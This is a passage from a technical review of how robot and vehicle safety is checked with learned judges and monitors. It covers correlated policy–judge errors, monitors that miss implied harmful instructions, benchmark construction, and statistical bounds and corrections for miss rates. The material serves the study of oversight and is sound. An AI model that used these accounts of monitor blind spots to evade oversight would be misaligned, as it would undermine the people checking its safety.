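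With the error rates in the example, the judge would catch about a fifth of the policy's errors if the correlation were 0.53, and about four-fifths if it were 0.07. These are only rough indications, because none of the three studies paired a robot policy with its judge. Errors can also correlate because of the questions, since a hard or wrongly labelled question tends to count as an error for every model. But when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between frontier models stayed almost the same on their main set of questions.

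Adding judges helps little when their errors are correlated. A standard formula for the effective number of independent votes in a panel of n judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. It gives 2.2 for Kohli's nine. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Asking one model several times helps even less. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models each traced paths through the same pictures three times. When two runs of a model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong answer in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

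### Does a shared backbone explain the overlap?

Developers often build a robot policy on a vision-language model, and the judge may use the same backbone (the large pretrained network underneath). The evidence is mixed on whether sharing a backbone causes the policy and the judge to make the same errors.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimate that in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, the model's internal layers had encoded the object and the attribute in question, such as its colour, but the model did not use this evidence. Two systems that share an image encoder could therefore still differ in how they use its output. *SAFE* (2025) similarly detects a robot policy's failures from the policy's own internal features, which differ between successful and failed runs. A mistake is completely undetectable from a shared representation only if that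 representation has already lost the relevant distinction, as may have happened with the plane that a classifier encoded as a ship.

A different backbone does not guarantee different errors either. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports that pairs of models, including pairs from different families, tended to fail together when neither model's answers were sensitive to the picture. Among the frontier judges studied by Hossain and colleagues, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models, so switching to another company's model would have made almost no difference to the correlation.

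### Do monitors catch what the policy would not have avoided?

A monitor improves safety only when the policy would otherwise have gone wrong. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, applied this standard to seven monitors that screen harmful requests to a language model. All seven were better at catching requests the model would have refused anyway than those it would have answered. At the same false-alarm rate, no pair in which either monitor could raise the alarm did better than the best single monitor. Karne attributes the overlap between what the monitors catch and what the model refuses to their shared sensitivity to how openly a request states its aim.

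Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, found the same weakness in monitors that screen instructions to robots. The main policy they tested carried out tasks with a harmful purpose about as often as harmless ones, so it executed nearly everything the monitors missed. When the instruction only implied the harm, human annotators recognised it in 82% of cases, while the three main monitors detected it in at most 6%. Those monitors used only the text. One that also used images of the scene might do better, although the scene often doesn't show a person's purpose either.

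Guan and colleagues show that the overlap can arise even when the judge isn't used to train the policy. Their policy sets the parameters of a scripted arm controller, and it was trained only on attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. A common failure was a "hover", in which the gripper still holds the cube above the tray floor.

| | Untrained policy | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
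| Attempts that end in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers that the judge approves | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Attempts with an approved hover | 5.0% | 0.9% |

Training removed most of the high hovers, which are easy to see. More of the remaining ones were below the rim of the tray, where a low camera cannot see the gap under the cube. In a separate test, the judge approved 148 of 160 low hovers and none of 160 high ones.

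The robot still became safer overall, since approved hovers fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts. But the miss rate measured on the old policy no longer applied. Multiplying the new hover rate by the old miss rate would predict approved hovers in about 0.5% of attempts, below the actual 0.9%. The size of the shift may differ on other robots. The trained policies produced only 175 hovers, and just over half of the rise in the miss rate also appeared when the researchers refitted the controller without selecting successes.

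### Is judging easier than acting?

Defenders of learned judges reply that checking a solution is often easier than producing one. A robot arm carrying a cup around a laptop has to plan a path, keep its grip and coordinate its joints, while a judge only has to detect whether the path crosses the laptop.

A judge that errs less often than the policy must catch some of the policy's errors, however correlated their errors are. If the policy errs in a fraction p of scenes and the judge in a smaller fraction q, the judge catches at least 1 − q/p of the policy's errors, because every error it misses is also an error of its own. For example, if the policy errs in 5% of scenes and the judge in 1%, the judge catches at least 80% of the policy's errors. A judge that errs in 10% of scenes could miss all of them. The guaranteed share also shrinks as the policy improves. Once the policy errs in only 1%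 of scenes, the judge with the 1% error rate could miss every error.

A judge could notice many robot failures without being able to control a robot arm. *Body and Soul* (2026) estimates that 43% of the failures it examined involved a wrong decision. In 24% the robot chose the wrong target, and in 19% it lost track of the order of steps or its progress. A vision-language model can check such choices against the instruction and the scene. Alerting the robot was not enough, however, because its ability to recover was the bottleneck. Only 0.3% of the failures involved breaking a task constraint, so the study provides little evidence about safety rules.

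Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, measured how well 13 models judge whether a robot has succeeded, using 2,197 recorded attempts. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.50. Judging was nearly solved when the outcome depended on which object had visibly moved. When it depended on whether two parts had made contact, performance approached chance, and no model exceeded 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly tasks. Models also tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous, and more reasoning did not correct this. In a safety monitor, the same tendency would produce misses. Cropping the recording to the region that determined the outcome raised the best model's score by about two percentage points.

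Those attempts were already over, but a safety judge has to predict what an action will do. The top models that Jindal and colleagues tested did worse at this than at naming the likely injury.

Judging therefore has an advantage when the hard part is movement or planning and the mistake leaves visible evidence in time to stop it. The advantage disappears when both systems need a fact that neither has. If a planner mistakes a full opaque mug for an empty one, a judge that sees the same picture will probably make the same mistake, however easy the rule is to apply.

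### Different training and different sensors

Another reply is that engineers can choose a judge whose errors differ from the policy's. The low error correlation between frontier and small open models shows that this is possible. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, frontier models were wrong about 11% of the time, with an average error correlation of 0.44. By the formula for joint errors, one frontier model checking another would dispute about half of its wrong choices and 6% of its right ones. The small open models were wrong about 34% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the frontier models. A small model would therefore dispute about 57% of a frontier model's wrong choices, but also a third of its right ones. The weaker judge would catch slightly more errors but raise about five times as many false alarms.

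Judges that use different signals can also complement each other. The monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a vision-language model, which assesses whether the task is progressing, with a statistical check on whether the robot's successive actions are consistent. Together they detected every failure in one set of tests, but false alarms rose to 13%.

The right fix depends on why the models make the same errors. Suppose a gripper is holding a cube just above a tray, and the tray's rim hides the gap between them. A judge trained on different data still couldn't see the gap in the same image, but a sensor that reports whether the gripper is holding something would reveal the error from any camera angle. If two models have instead both learned to classify anyone standing at a kerb as waiting for a taxi, a second camera won't help because it will show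 the same posture. Developers would then need a model trained on different examples, or a person, to check the judgment.

### How ASIMOV-2.0 was made

A judge that errs independently of the policy still needs a test record, and models now help to write the tests. Jindal and colleagues built their ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark in several steps:

1. They took injury reports from 2023 from a system that covers about 100 American hospitals, and rebalanced them across types of injury. For the picture test, they drew up a list of robot limits informed by industrial safety standards.
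2. A generator model turned this material into short scenarios. For the injury texts, it also wrote an action meant to have a particular effect, such as reducing the risk.
3. A critic model, which is optional in the design, could check that a scenario was clear and close to its source and that the action was not trivially safe or unsafe. The generator then revised its work in response.
4. The generator wrote prompts for Google's image generator Imagen and its video generator Veo 3. The text came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a Google model.
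5. Human raters labelled the results, with five people for each injury text and video. The researchers discarded the disputed items, as well as videos that looked unrealistic or broke the laws of physics.

The benchmark's answers are not circular, because people supplied them. If Gemini generated a scenario as a harmless one but the raters saw a danger, the raters' answer counted. But the models still influenced which questions the benchmark contains, because raters cannot add a hazard that the generator left out or that Veo 3 could not draw. The hospital reports reduce this problem, since real accidents determined the topics, but each report is only a few lines long, so the model still has to invent the room, the people and the action. The reports also cover only injuries, so they rarely include hazards that mainly damage property, such as water spilled on a laptop.

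As a hypothetical example, suppose a judge catches 90% of the hazards that a generator would produce and 10% of those it would not. If the second group makes up a fifth of real hazards, the judge scores 90% on the generator's benchmark but catches only 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of hazards in use. Perfect human labels on the benchmark would not reveal the difference, because the benchmark leaves out the second group.

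Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the test and was also evaluated on it. It lost less accuracy on the videos than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. It may be better at understanding video, or it may have benefited from how Google's models depict accidents. The published results cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a second set of videos from another company's generator, or real recordings, would help.

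FailBench uses existing recordings from 14 sources, 12 of which show real robots. Three-quarters of the failures happened naturally, and the outcome labels came from the people or simulators that produced each source. Navasardyan and colleagues avoided relying on staged failures because a detector can learn to recognise traces of the staging. Five detectors trained to recognise robot failures did worse on this mixture than the general models they were built from, which suggests that high scores on a single source can be misleading. But nobody wants to collect thousands of real accidents for safety work, so generated scenes may be the only practical way to test some rare dangers.

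### When human labels end the regress

Human labels stop the regress in which each model seems to need another model to check it, because h(x) is by definition the verdict of competent and informed people. Using these labels answers the definitional charge completely and most of the evidential one, and lets engineers measure the correlation behind the statistical charge. Human labels do all this only under certain conditions.

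The raters need the relevant facts, which the picture alone may not show, and they should answer before they see the model's verdict so that it cannot influence them. Even then, people share some mistakes, though fewer than models do, so their answers are not fully independent. The calculation that reduced nine models to about two independent votes gave between 4.0 and 5.8 for Kohli's human annotators.

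The labels must also come from scenes that the current policy produces. After a policy improves, its old failures may be easier to spot than its new ones, as they were with the cube and the tray. Guan and colleagues recommend testing the judge on failures that the policy produces and keeping extra test cases close to the boundary between success and failure. They also advise reporting the share of failures that the judge misses together with the rate of missed failures per attempt.

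Finally, people have to check scenes that the judge approved. In many review systems, staff see only what the model has flagged, so they can correct false alarms but never find a miss. For the company with 10,000 simulated crossings, any misses would be among the 9,990 that the model approved. People would need to watch a random sample of those, and the sample would have to be larger to rule out rarer misses.

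## Can statistical testing bound the errors of the model that judges?

Engineers can replace the grounding assumption with an error rate measured on a sample of scenes that people have labelled. They use the misses in the sample to calculate how high the model's true miss rate could plausibly be. This bound applies only to scenes like those in the sample.

### No misses in n scenes

Suppose testers draw n unsafe scenes independently from those the car will meet, and the model flags all of them. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

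(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. The 95% is the test's confidence level, not the model's accuracy. If the true miss rate were above 3/n, a test of this size would produce at least one miss at least 95% of the time.

A test with no misses on 3,000 unsafe scenes therefore puts the miss rate below 0.1%. A car that meets one unsafe scene every ten hours meets 1,000 in 10,000 hours, so the model would miss at most about one of them. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day covers 10,000 hours daily, so the bound allows about one miss a day. A miss leads to harm only if the driving policy also fails to stop. To lower the bound to one miss per million hours, testers would need a test with no misses on 300,000 unsafe scenes.

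One miss in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. If developers then adjust the prompt, they need to repeat the test on new scenes. A clean result on the same scenes would not support the bound, because they chose the prompt to pass those scenes.

Small tests are good at exposing bad judges. A model that misses one unsafe scene in ten has only a 4% chance of catching all of 30 unsafe scenes. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) applied the rule of three to a language-model judge that checked a company's ordering assistant. The automatic gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, so its recall was at most about 3/23, or 13%. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had written a note about a suspected fault in 125, but the program that decided whether a conversation passed never read those notes.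 A robot's monitor could fail in the same way, so a test has to cover the whole system, from the camera to the brake.

### What counts as one scene

At ten frames per second, 3,000 frames are five minutes of video. If they show 30 ten-second crossings, and the model either recognises or misses the pedestrian for the whole of each crossing, the sample size is 30 and the bound is about 10%, not 0.1%. Even if the correlation between frames of the same crossing is 0.9, 100 frames count as only 1.1 independent ones under the formula for effective votes. Testers should therefore count each crossing once and decide beforehand what counts as a miss, for example failing to raise an alarm in time to brake. Separate crossings can also share a cause of error if they were filmed at the same junction on the same wet afternoon.

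Independent unsafe scenes are slow to collect. If one occurs every ten hours, collecting 3,000 takes 30,000 hours of driving, and somebody has to find them in the recordings. Testers can't use the judge to find them, because the search would leave out the scenes the judge misses. Searching for hard braking avoids that problem but finds only dangers that the driver noticed. Actors and simulators can supply scenes faster, but the bound then applies only to staged or simulated scenes.

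Sampling what the judge approved is easier. The company whose judge approved 9,990 of 10,000 simulated crossings could have people check 3,000 of the approved ones at random. If they found no violation, at most about 0.1% of the approved crossings, or ten, would contain one. This does not bound the miss rate, because even if the judge's ten objections were all correct, it could have missed ten other violations, or half of the total.

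### Conformal prediction

Developers can use the 3/n rule to test a threshold they have already chosen, or conformal prediction to choose one from labelled scenes. For example, a model might divide its confidence between "about to cross" and "waiting". Engineers who want the monitor's answers to include the right label 90% of the time could use conformal prediction to set the threshold.

1. People label nine scenes that played no part in training.
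2. For each scene, the program calculates 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the right label. In order, the nine results are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70.
3. The program takes the result in position (9 + 1) × 0.9 = 9, which is 0.70. (It rounds the position up when it is not a whole number.)
4. For each new scene, the monitor returns every label whose confidence is at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

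If the model gives "waiting" a confidence of 0.85, the monitor returns only that label. If the model splits its confidence 0.6 to 0.4 between "waiting" and "about to cross", the monitor returns both. A cautious car stops whenever the returned labels include "about to cross".

The method works because the new scene's result is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the other nine. The monitor leaves out the right label only if the new result is the largest, which happens one time in ten. This holds however poor the model is, but a poor model will often make the monitor return both labels, so the car will stop needlessly. *CPNav* (2026) applies the method to robots searching for objects and points out that developers do not need to retrain the model or access its weights.

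The guarantee requires the new scene to be exchangeable with the calibration scenes. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* explains this as meaning that the scenes come from the same distribution and their order doesn't matter. Even then, the 90% is an average over all scenes. If 4% of scenes are unsafe, a monitor could reach 90% and be wrong about every unsafe one. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating only on unsafe scenes, so that the 90% refers to the share of unsafe scenes the monitor catches. But if a tenth of the unsafe scenes happen at night, the monitor could still reach 90% while missing all of those. Calibrating separately for night scenes would fix this, but each further kind of scene needs its own labelled sample.

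The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With nine scenes, about one set in 20 produces a threshold whose true error rate is above 28%. That figure is the exact bound for n = 9, which 3/n approximates. Achieving 99.9% unsafe recall on average requires at least 999 unsafe scenes, or about 3,000 if engineers also want 95% confidence that their own threshold achieves it.

Video adds a difficulty because moments in one run depend on each other. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses a vision-language model to choose among a robot's possible actions, and calibrates on whole sequences instead of single moments. Hoxha and colleagues compare two ways of calibrating a monitor for temporal formulas. The first bounds the error at each moment. This bound has to cover every moment the formula refers to, so it loosens as formulas get longer. The second bounds the error in the formula's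 final value. This bound hardly changes with length, but the network must predict that value directly, which is harder.

### Calibration joined to model checking

In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) combined conformal prediction with a model checker for a driving agent. The agent uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, to look at a scene and write a short plan, such as "Wait for the light to turn green. Turn right." They calculate one score for whether the model has recognised the objects and another for whether the plan obeys the rules. They call both "uncertainty scores", although a higher score means less uncertainty.

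The recognition step was calibrated on 3,000 objects in 542 images from the driving simulator Carla. The usual method fixes an error rate and returns a set of labels. Here, the calculation finds the error rate that would leave only the model's top answer in the set, and derives a confidence score from it. If the score falls below 0.7, the robot takes another picture. The usual theorem requires an error rate chosen before the picture arrives, so it does not directly guarantee a score that varies from picture to picture.

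For plans, a program turns the text into a chain of states, and the model checker NuSMV tests it against ten rules, such as "always (pedestrian → wait)". The vision-language model is also asked whether its plan obeys the rules, and its confidence in "yes" is the raw score. With 400 simulated images, the checker's results serve as the calibration labels, so people don't have to label the plans. While driving, the robot needs only the calibrated score, and it carries out a plan if the score is at least 0.7.

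In a test on 50 real driving scenes, taking new pictures raised the average recognition score from 0.842 to 0.936. Further training on plans that had passed the checker raised the average probability of obeying the rules from 0.316 to 0.959. Four of the 50 plans still broke a rule, and all four scored below 0.7, so the violation rate among executed plans fell from 8% to 0%.

Four bad plans are too few to show that the threshold works. A threshold that let through half of all bad plans would still stop all four about 6% of the time. At most 46 plans were executed, and seeing no violations in 46 plans is compatible with a true violation rate of about 6%. The paper also does not report how many good plans the threshold held back.

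The calibration has a more basic limit, because its scores come only from plans that passed the checker. They can be used to estimate how many good plans a confidence threshold would accept, but not to bound how many bad plans it would accept, since the model might be just as confident in those. Calibration also cannot detect a mistake in the rules. One of the ten rules requires the car to move forward when there is no stop sign or traffic light, and another requires it to wait for a pedestrian, so no plan can satisfy both when a pedestrian is on a road without a sign or light.

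*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), a successor from the same group, accepts rules in plain language. A language model predicts whether a plan obeys a rule and explains why, and a small network estimates the probability that a model checker would agree. The language model's verdict matched the checker's in more than 90% of cases in each of four settings, including real outdoor driving. *RepV* defines a plan as "safe" when the model and the checker agree, even if they agree that the plan breaks the rule. A robot must therefore use the verdict as well as the probability. The estimate measures agreement with a formula, so the grounding assumption is still needed to connect that formula to the street.

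### Judges that can decline to answer

A judge can also decline to answer when it is unsure. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for language models that choose the better of two written answers. The user sets a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and the judge answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. The method sets this threshold using about 500 human-labelled pairs, starting very high and lowering it step by step. Each step calculates an upper bound on the disagreement rate among the pairs the judge would answer, and the process stops before that bound exceeds 15%. If there are no disagreements, the 95% upper bound is again 3/n.

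The program measures a model's confidence by showing it examples of several people's preferences, asking it to answer as each person would, and averaging the results. If a small model's confidence is too low, the program passes the question to a larger one. If the largest model's confidence is also too low, the program gives no verdict.

On conversations that users had rated, the method met the 85% target in 91% of 1,000 trials and answered 63% of the questions. Accepting GPT-4's judgments whenever its own confidence was above 85% met the target in 0.1% of trials. The method's 91% is in line with its guarantee, which allowed for failure in 10% of trials.

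For a robot, the last step would be to ask a person or stop safely. A robot arm can hold a mug still while somebody checks whether it is full, but a car at a crossing has no time to ask, so it has to slow down when the judge declines to answer. If the judge declined more than a third of the time, as in that experiment, either robot would be tiresome to use. People may not settle the question either, since Jung and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with each other less on the questions the system declined (82%) than on those it answered (90%).

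The target also needs to change, since a judge that always answers "safe" would meet almost any agreement target when danger is rare. For a safety monitor, engineers would have to bound the share of unsafe scenes that the judge labels safe with high confidence, because those misses never reach a person.

### Correcting a violation rate

Sometimes engineers don't need every verdict to be right, only an accurate estimate of how often a policy breaks a rule. If they know the judge's error rates, they can correct its count. Let θ be the true violation rate, Se the share of violations that the judge flags (its unsafe recall), and Sp the share of acceptable runs that it passes. The judge then flags a share

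q = Se × θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

of all runs. Solving for θ gives

θ = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to language-model judges.

Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 crossings, or 5%. Measured against human labels, it catches 80% of violations and passes 97% of acceptable crossings. The corrected violation rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%. So about 260 of the crossings were real violations, of which the judge caught about 208 and missed about 52. The other 292 or so flags were false alarms.

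The corrected estimate is also uncertain because the judge's error rates are themselves estimates. If those rates were measured on 100 violations and 400 acceptable crossings, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 4.8%. Nearly all of that width comes from the false-alarm rate, since a small error in it affects the 97% of crossings that are acceptable. With 4,000 labelled acceptable crossings, which are easier to collect than violations, the interval narrows to between 1.7% and 3.5%.

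Engineers could also spend the same labelling effort on a random sample of crossings, without the judge. Lee and colleagues derive a formula for when the judge helps. If a judge is 95% accurate on runs both with and without violations, using it gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone only when the violation rate is above about 6%. For a judge that is 99% accurate, the threshold is about 1%. The method is therefore least useful for rare violations, which matter most in safety work. On a benchmark of chatbot conversations, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone.

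In a related method, people label a random subset of the runs, and the average difference between their verdicts and the judge's is added to the judge's overall estimate. If the judge flagged 25 of 500 crossings in the subset and people found 13 violations, the estimate would fall by 2.4 percentage points. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses this approach to correct the results of many simulated robot trials with a few real ones.

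Neither method can correct a judge that flags nothing because, as Zhang and colleagues note about the ordering assistant, a flagged rate of zero contains no information about the true rate. Correction can also overshoot. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), it changed an estimated difference between two versions of a system from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, while the reference rater, itself a language model, found 7.0. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of their assignment, uses the corrected figure as a secondary check. Its main results are the number of violations that ordinary code can verify, which is a lower bound, and that number plus the judge's uncorrected flags. A driving simulator could likewise count collisions itself and leave only the semantic violations to the judge.

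### Does distribution shift empty these guarantees?

All of these methods assume that future scenes resemble the labelled ones. Critics object that this resemblance never lasts, because a robot moves to a new city, winter comes, pedestrians learn how the car behaves, or developers update the policy. Even a small change can break a strict bound. Suppose the bound is 0.1% and the model misses exactly 0.1% of familiar unsafe scenes, but 1% of unsafe scenes are now of a new kind that it always misses. The overall miss rate is then 0.99 × 0.1% + 1%, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the bound.

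Defenders of statistical testing can reply that some changes don't affect the miss rate. If unsafe scenes become more frequent but look the same, the rate stays at 0.1%, and engineers only have to multiply it by the new number of unsafe scenes to get the expected number of misses. Lee and colleagues prove that their correction also stays unbiased when the violation rate changes, provided the judge's error rates on violations and on acceptable runs stay the same.

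That condition often fails when the policy changes. The judge that watched a simulated arm put a cube in a tray missed a larger share of the hovering failures once training had removed most of the obvious ones. If a judge's recall falls from 80% to 50% while the true violation rate is 2%, an engineer who still uses the old figures will calculate a violation rate of 1.2%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such errors grow as recall + specificity − 1 shrinks. When the paper compared two language models on biology questions using one set of error rates for both, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

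Another reply is that the guarantees can hold in practice even when their assumptions fail. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another, and the judge still met its target in more than 90% of trials. But both groups answered the same kinds of questions from the same website, so the change was milder than moving a robot from a warehouse to a hospital.

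Engineers can also try to show that no shift has occurred. Bhatt and colleagues calibrated in a simulator and tested on real streets. To justify this, they compared the image encoder's confidence in its correct answers in both settings, found that the two distributions matched closely, and concluded that the data were identically distributed. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion because it leaves out the wrong answers. The encoder could make many more mistakes on real streets while the distributions still matched.

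The most reliable approach is to sample again after each change, so that each bound applies to a particular policy, place and period. If an unsafe scene occurs every ten hours of operation, a robot working ten hours a day would need more than eight years to encounter 3,000 of them. A fleet of 1,000 cars working the same hours would need three days, but those cars would already be on the road with an untested judge.

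## Which verification claims can such a system support?

A statistical bound covers one policy, in one place, over one period, and developers who base a claim on it have to state all three. The phrase "verified safe" leaves them out, and developers could use it for a proof about a model's labels or for a year of supervised trials. The table lists, from least to most demanding, five claims they might make about the robot arm that must not carry an open container of liquid above electronics.

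| Claim | Example for the robot arm | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| This recorded run breaks the rule | "On Tuesday the arm carried an open cup of water over a laptop" | The recording, and a person who knows what was in the cup |
| The system satisfies the formula as the model reads it | "The arm never holds anything the model labels open liquid above anything the model labels electronics" | A proof or exhaustive check that takes the model's labels as given |
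| The system obeys the intended rule if the grounding assumption holds on a stated set of scenes | "In these six offices, if the model recognises every open container and every device, no open liquid passes above electronics" | The same proof, a description of the set, and a way to detect that the robot has left it |
| The system breaks the intended rule at most at a stated rate in a stated environment | "In these six offices, at most one trip in 1,000 takes open liquid above electronics, with 95% confidence" | About 3,000 randomly sampled trips in which people find no violation |
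| The system never breaks the intended rule | "The arm never carries open liquid above electronics" | A definition of both terms for every possible scene, and a proof that the robot always recognises them |

### What the evidence has to show

The published proofs about RoboGuard and the semantic safety filter are sound only relative to the model's interpretation, so they support the claim about the formula under that interpretation. They rule out certain faults in the planner and the enforcement software.

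The intended rule follows directly from the formula and the grounding assumption, so anyone who has the proof can make the conditional claim without proving anything further. The claim's value depends on how precisely they describe the set of scenes. A claim about "ordinary offices" is too vague to test, but a colleague can inspect six named offices where the ceiling lights are on and everyone uses clear cups. Specifying clear cups also removes the problem of the opaque mug.

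Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a simple way to turn a conditional proof into a probability. If the assumptions behind the proof fail with probability at most ε at each step, the system obeys its specification for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

Suppose the grounding assumption fails in at most one check out of 10,000, and the arm checks ten times per second during a one-minute trip. The probability that the arm completes the trip without a violation is then at least 0.9999^600, or about 94%. For 100 trips, this lower bound falls to about 0.2%, which is too low to be useful. The arm would probably do much better than that because a model's errors tend to cluster, but the formula doesn't account for clustering.

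Measuring the violation rate over whole trips avoids this problem. People watch a random sample of trips and count violations, without relying on the proof or the judge. At 40 trips a day, 3,000 trips take 75 days, and a significant change to the planner means starting over.

No number of trips can show that the arm never breaks the rule, but developers can get closer by replacing the rule with a stricter one that has no semantic terms. Dalrymple and colleagues call such conditions "conservative" and describe them as sufficient but not necessary for safety. For example, the arm might never hold anything above a desk. A safety filter can enforce that geometrically, and the intended rule then holds as long as people keep electronics only on desks, an assumption an office manager can check by walking around. However, the arm can no longer put a cup on a desk. Giving the robot sealed bottles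 instead would restrict it less and would remove the open liquid altogether.

Engineers can also specify the outcome instead of the perception. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can define safety for a whole vehicle even when they cannot define correct behaviour for its object detector. The rule "the car never touches a pedestrian" does not require a definition of "about to cross", and a simulator can check it exactly, although the car still has to predict what people will do. The outcome rule is weaker, however, because a car that forces a pedestrian to jump back satisfies it.

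### Finding faults with an unreliable judge

A single recording is enough to show that the arm can break the rule, but a claim that it never does must hold for every run. A judge too weak to support any safety claim can therefore still be a good tool for finding faults.

Suppose a company has recorded 10,000 trips of 30 seconds each, and 40 of them contain a violation. Its judge flags half of the violations and 2% of the acceptable trips, so it flags 20 real violations and about 199 others. A person can watch those 219 clips in under two hours, compared with 83 hours for the whole collection. Once the person has confirmed the 20 violations, the company can claim that the robot committed them, whatever the judge's error rate. But the 9,781 trips that the judge passed contain another 20 violations, so the company can't use the judge's results to claim that those trips are free of violations.

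A confirmed violation also helps engineers locate the fault. If the model's verdict at that moment was "safe", the grounding assumption failed. If the verdict was "unsafe" and the arm moved anyway, the enforcement software failed. A single violation does not refute a claim about rates, since a limit of one trip in 1,000 allows some violations.

A person must be able to see the fault, so a solver's counterexample of 512 numbers does not count as a violation in this sense. For a violation found in a simulator, people must also rule out errors in the simulated physics.

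Repeated fault-finding with the same judge can make developers think they are closer to proving that no violations remain. If they fix the causes of the 20 violations it found and run it again, the second search may find nothing, although the other 20 are still there. The second result mainly shows that the developers have fixed the violations this judge can detect. The problem is worse when the judge's errors correlate with the policy's.

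### A judge that can only add stops

Engineers can also reduce the harm from wrong verdicts by restricting what the judge controls. If ordinary software already keeps the arm from hitting anything, the arm can stop safely from any position, and the judge can only stop the arm, then the collision guarantee still holds even if the judge answers at random. When the judge misses a hazard, the arm does what it would have done without a judge, and a false alarm delays the task.

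This protection disappears if the judge can also lift a restriction. If a developer lets the model overrule the distance sensor when the obstacle is only a curtain, the arm could hit a person whom the model mislabels as a curtain. The model in Google DeepMind's demonstration with a humanoid also lifted a restriction when it let the robot resume work. A more cautious design would leave the restart to a person or a separate sensor.

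People can also undo the protection. If a factory raises the arm's speed limit because it has added a semantic monitor, the monitor's misses matter more, even though the monitor can still only add stops.

Stopping also has to be safe. If the judge detects the danger only when the cup is above the laptop, freezing the arm leaves the water there, so the arm should retreat the way it came. On a road, an unnecessary stop can cause an accident. Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes hard for a pedestrian who is only waiting for a taxi, and another car follows one second behind. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car needs a gap of 21 metres but has only 14, so it hits the first. Even in ordinary simulated driving, the small classifier LSRE gave false warnings far too often to justify emergency braking on every warning.

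The response can instead depend on how much time is left. A car can ease off the accelerator at a doubtful verdict and brake hard only when a distance sensor confirms that somebody is in the road. A related design, the black-box simplex architecture, pairs an advanced controller with a simple, conservative one. Nobody has to verify that the advanced controller is always safe (Ammann, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025). The system checks a short way ahead whether the conservative controller could still recover, and switches to it while it still can. For the car, this means starting to slow down while gentle braking is still enough. The switch depends on accurately predicting which situations are recoverable, which again includes predicting whether the pedestrian will step out.

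Monitors like this are already used for software agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies of agents built on language models, finds that runtime monitoring is the only formal method with demonstrated use in production, though its guarantees cover only the next step or a short period. In one study it cites, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. Similarly, a judge that always stops the arm before it reaches the laptop prevents a spill but also keeps the arm from getting the cup to the shelf.

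### Benchmarks that read the simulator's state

A simulator knows where every object is, so a program can check some rules without a judge. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, did this for vision-language-action models. They added safety checks to two existing sets of simulated tasks, one on tabletops and one in kitchens, without changing the tasks themselves. The checks are formulas in signal temporal logic and cover eight kinds of condition:

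- contact force between the arm and furniture, between a held object and furniture, and at its peak anywhere (limit 200 newtons)
- movement of objects that are not part of the task (limit 5 mm)
- tilt of a held object during transport (limit 15°)
- downward slip of an object in the gripper (2 cm counts as a slip)
- torque in the robot's joints, and contact between parts of the arm

Each formula applies only to tasks where it makes sense. For example, putting a bottle in a wine rack requires tilting it, so the program drops the tilt limit for that task.

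The results show that a success rate alone can miss many violations. Fifteen tabletop policies succeeded in more than 90% of their runs, but each broke at least one condition in 18% to 28% of all its runs. In the kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successful runs included a violation. Five of the kitchen policies had success rates from 43% to 82%, yet all five had no violations in 49% to 52% of their runs.

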